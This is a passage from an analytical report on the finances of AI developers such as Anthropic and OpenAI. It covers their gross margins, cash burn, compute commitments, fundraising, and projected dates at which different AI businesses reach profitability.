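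Anthropic's inference costs in 2025 were 23% higher than it had planned (Deep News' *Revenue Soars as Anthropic Lowers Gross Margin Forecast* (2026)), which is enough to explain the whole margin shortfall. If Anthropic had planned to spend 50 cents of each dollar of revenue on inference, a 23% overrun would raise that to about 61 cents and cut the margin from 50% to about 39%.

The forecast of more than 70% by 2027, made in the same period, proved too cautious, although accounting may explain part of the difference.

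Cash burn, which is how much more cash a company spends than it brings in, has been even harder to predict. In March 2026, Axios put OpenAI's projected burn for the year at $14 billion. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company now expects $45 billion, about 80% more than its own earlier forecast.

### Current projections

As of January 2026, OpenAI was targeting a gross margin of at least 70% by 2029. To reach 70% from 33% in 2025, it needs an average f of about 1.2, which means cutting serving cost per dollar of revenue by 18% a year. Anthropic has recently cut its serving cost per dollar of revenue much faster than that, but OpenAI's rose in 2025.

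OpenAI's profit forecasts are more demanding. It expects revenue to triple from $35 billion in 2026 to $105 billion in 2027, and to burn another $40 billion in cash. That would require average monthly revenue of $8.75 billion in 2027, about twice the pace at the end of September. If revenue only doubled to $70 billion and spending matched the forecast, OpenAI would burn $75 billion.

The starting point is already in some doubt. An earlier projection put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $70 billion or more by the end of 2026 (EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revenue Projection Reaches $105 Billion by 2027* (2026)). But revenue of $35 billion for the year leaves about $12.6 billion for the fourth quarter, or about $50 billion annualised, roughly the pace OpenAI had reached in September. Either most of the growth will come in December or OpenAI now expects less growth.

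On these forecasts, OpenAI spends $2.29 for each dollar of revenue in 2026 and $1.38 in 2027. If the ratio kept falling at that rate, the company would stop burning cash in early 2028. However, a July 2026 presentation projected a total burn of $278 billion from 2026 to 2030 (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). If that total still holds, OpenAI will burn another $193 billion from 2028 to 2030.

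The formula can't predict when a developer will cover all its costs, because the developer can spend any extra gross profit on training. OpenAI could have a normal gross margin years before it stops needing investors.

Anthropic expected positive cash flow in 2027 or 2028, according to Futurum Group. Its operations already brought in $6.6 billion of cash in the first nine months of 2026, before subtracting investment in equipment. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* describes annualised revenue of $65 billion as a third of the company's projection for 2028, which implies a projection of about $195 billion. Revenue was running at $80 billion a year in October, so it still has to grow about 2.4-fold to reach that. Anthropic warns in its prospectus, "We expect our revenue growth rate to decline over time."

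In June 2026, PitchBook published the most detailed independent scenarios. It counts all computing as a cost of serving, so its gross margins are much lower than the margin in Anthropic's accounts.

| Scenario | Gross margin | Revenue in 2030 | Fair value of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bear | Below 35% | $150–200 billion | $180–290 billion |
| Base | 40–50% | $250–350 billion | $550–875 billion |
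| Bull | Above 55% | $400–500 billion | $1.15–1.65 trillion |

Anthropic was worth about $1.4 trillion in early December, which matches the bull case, but its margin on PitchBook's measure was 42% in the third quarter, which fits the base case. Investors who accept these scenarios are therefore paying for a margin improvement of at least 13 percentage points and very fast growth.

PitchBook named that quarter as the test of whether Anthropic's gains would last, because Anthropic would start paying full price for SpaceX's computing. Compute costs rose from 48 to 58 cents per dollar of revenue, so the gains partly reversed. But 58 cents is close to the 56 cents Anthropic had projected for the second quarter, before the full price applied.

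### Fixed commitments

The formula assumes that serving cost rises and falls with sales, but Anthropic's contracts make that less true each year. By early November 2026, the company had agreed to about $895 billion of future purchases and leases. Sacra reports that about half of this falls before 2031 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045.

The $69.8 billion due in the 12 months from October 2026 is about 1.8 times Anthropic's annualised third-quarter spending on computing. To keep computing at 58 cents per dollar of revenue, Anthropic would need revenue of about $120 billion over those 12 months. If revenue stayed at October's pace, it would total $80 billion, and the commitments would equal 87 cents per dollar of revenue.

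After that, the commitments average about $116 billion a year until the end of 2030, or about 60% of the $195 billion in revenue that Anthropic seems to project for 2028. These comparisons are rough because accountants spread some payments over several years and Anthropic will probably sign more contracts.

Most customers can leave at short notice, so Anthropic bears the risk that demand is lower than expected. Suppose a developer commits to spending $40 on serving capacity and plans for $100 of revenue.

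| Outcome | Revenue | Gross margin with fixed capacity | Gross margin if it could return unused capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand as planned | $100 | 60% | 60% |
| Demand 25% below plan | $75 | 47% | 60% |
| Demand 50% below plan | $50 | 20% | 60% |
| Demand 25% below plan, prices cut by 30% | $52.50 | 24% | 43% |
| Demand 50% below plan, prices cut by 30% | $35 | −14% | 43% |

Low utilisation also delays the date the formula gives. If utilisation falls from 80% to 60%, serving cost rises by a third relative to revenue. Offsetting that increase takes about three months when f is 3, but more than eight months when f is 1.5.

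A developer's reported gross margin may not show such a shortfall. If the developer uses the idle chips for training, it can record their cost as research, so the gross margin stays at 60% while the operating loss grows. Total compute per dollar of revenue is therefore a better measure of whether a developer has bought too much.

Some of the commitments are easier to end than others. Anthropic's computing contract with SpaceX, which sells competing models, runs to May 2029, but either company can end it with 90 days' notice. PitchBook estimates that moving the work elsewhere would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion.

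Other contracts shift risk to suppliers. Cape Fear Advisors describes a company that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. The company has about $35 billion of debt. Broadcom, a chip company, guarantees $29 billion of it and might have to pay if Anthropic couldn't. By contrast, a lease on about 401 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Kentucky lasts 20 years, much longer than anyone can forecast demand for AI.

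The closest comparable figure for OpenAI is a plan to spend about $856 billion on computing and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030. This is a projection, and much of it may not be under contract, whereas Anthropic has already committed to about $448 billion before 2031. In February, OpenAI told investors it would spend about $600 billion, though that figure may have covered less infrastructure.

OpenAI projects $350 billion of revenue in 2030. If revenue grows at a steady rate from the $105 billion forecast for 2027, it will total about $880 billion over the five years to 2030. Computing and infrastructure would take about 97% of that, before staff, marketing and other costs. Stan points out that partners are financing much of the construction, which is how OpenAI could raise its spending plan while lowering its projected cash burn.

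### How long investors can fund the losses

AI shares fell in autumn 2026, but investors still bought more of Anthropic than it had first offered. The company planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each and sold 980 million at $83 (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*). The sale raised $81 billion, about a third more than the original offer would have raised at the midpoint of its price range. Dina later puts the total at more than $100 billion.

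Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, so it could afford a long price war. A further 20% price cut would cost it about $14 billion a year at third-quarter sales if customers didn't use more in response. But it also needs these funds for its computing contracts, which could use them up within a few years if growth disappointed.

OpenAI needs outside money more and is finding it harder to raise. Its operating loss was about $13.5 billion in the third quarter, including staff share awards. It has given investors more time to join a scaled-back $20 billion funding round at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The $20 billion would cover only about six months of its expected cash burn in 2027. Borrowing is expensive because OpenAI has no credit rating from the major agencies. The company has also postponed its stock market listing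 until 2027 (The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026)).

One investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told the Financial Times that the companies' valuations "do not deserve to be within 20 per cent of one another". OpenAI's target valuation was then about 11% below Anthropic's market value.

A lower valuation wouldn't necessarily stop OpenAI from raising money. To raise $40 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, it has to sell about 3% of the company. At half that valuation it has to sell about 6%, which existing shareholders could probably accept for a year or two. The greater danger is that too few investors will want to buy at any price close to what the company will accept.

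Most of this money pays for research and new capacity. Serving free users probably cost OpenAI less than a quarter of what it spent on research and development in 2025. If funding became scarce, OpenAI could save more by slowing its research than by closing its free plan. Cheap and free products might therefore survive tighter funding for longer than one would expect from the size of the losses.

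Smaller companies have less room to keep losing money. Ortutay reports that several technology companies have withdrawn planned listings, and that lenders worry about AI companies borrowing heavily with no clear path to profit. Some can still raise large sums. At the end of October, Baseten, which hosts AI models, was seeking $2 billion at a valuation of up to $30 billion, according to EconoTimes. A reseller with a negative gross margin can't assume it will get similar terms.

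### Dates and conditions for each business

Gross margins on usage-priced access have already normalised at Anthropic, if the threshold is 50%. Even if usage-based customers accounted for all of the company's cost of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, their gross margin would still have been about 82%. PitchBook had guessed that customers buying large volumes through the API, the interface that other companies' software uses, might have a margin of only 15% to 25%. Margins may still be that low for some big customers with large discounts, but the average is far higher.

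That margin leaves a lot of room for price cuts. With no change in usage or cost, prices would have to fall by about 64% to bring the margin down to 50%. There is much less room if revenue also has to pay for research. At third-quarter levels, a 42% fall in all of Anthropic's prices would leave it with nothing after paying its total computing bill. OpenAI probably earns a positive margin on usage-based sales too, but its prospectus will be the first good evidence.

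The date when flat-rate plans will cover their serving costs is harder to predict because sellers keep changing the allowances. Anthropic's subscriptions as a group probably cover theirs already. OpenAI's could do so during 2027 if f is at least 1.5, even if they now lose as much as the plan in the earlier example. If the amount of work subscribers give to agents grows as fast as tokens get cheaper, loss-making plans will not cover their costs unless sellers reduce allowances or charge for extra use.

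ChatGPT's free plan has started to earn substantial revenue from advertising. Landymore reports that OpenAI put its advertising revenue at $1 billion a year in August 2026, ten times the figure it gave in March. With about 950 million free users, that is roughly $1 per user a year. Serving each one cost $4 to $6 in 2025. If that cost hasn't changed, k is between 4 and 6.

Advertising would then cover the free plan's serving cost between late 2027 and spring 2029, if revenue per user doubles or triples each year and the cost stays flat. This could happen sooner because revenue has recently grown much faster, but part of that growth came from showing adverts to more people, which OpenAI can do only once. Anthropic has promised not to show adverts and needs them much less. Including free users would have lowered its expected 2025 gross margin only from 40% to 38%, so they cost it roughly $90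 million.

Resellers' margins depend on their suppliers' prices. In September, Anthropic cut the price of a typical agent request by 44%. If a company with Cursor's former margin of minus 23% got the same cut from its supplier and kept its own prices unchanged, its margin would rise to 31%. If competition made it lower its prices by 22%, its margin would be only 12%.

Cursor's gross margin had risen above zero by spring 2026. A reseller with a margin of zero at that time would reach 50% by spring 2027 if f were 2, or around the end of 2027 if f were 1.5. Companies that build their own cheaper models have the best chance of reaching 50% by these dates.

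For hosts of open-weight models, margins depend more on utilisation than on the year. Competition tends to make hosts pass falling costs on to customers, so f may stay close to 1. On the earlier estimate for Crusoe's DeepSeek service, a host needs about 58% utilisation for a 50% margin. A host that rents its chips would need higher utilisation if rents rise as they did in spring 2026.

Several of these estimates can soon be tested. Anthropic's results for the fourth quarter of 2026 will be the first to reflect September's price cuts for a full quarter. OpenAI's prospectus, if it lists in 2027, should show how it records the cost of free users.

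| Business | Date or condition | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage-priced access | Above 50% now at Anthropic; OpenAI's margin unpublished | Anthropic's total compute returns to 48 cents or less per dollar of revenue | Total compute stays above 58 cents for several quarters |
| Flat-rate plans | Above zero in 2027 if f is at least 1.5 | Sellers keep fees and allowances steady and report lower serving costs | New limits on agents, or larger allowances to match a rival |
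| Free tiers | Above zero between late 2027 and spring 2029 for ChatGPT | Advertising revenue of at least $2 billion a year by August 2027 | Revenue per user stalls, or users leave as adverts increase |
| Resellers | 50% during 2027 if f is between 1.5 and 2 | Total inference spending falls per dollar of revenue | Gross margin rises only because inference moves to marketing |
| Hosts of open-weight models | No date; about 58% utilisation for a 50% margin | Chip rents fall faster than token prices | Token prices fall while chips stand idle or rents rise |
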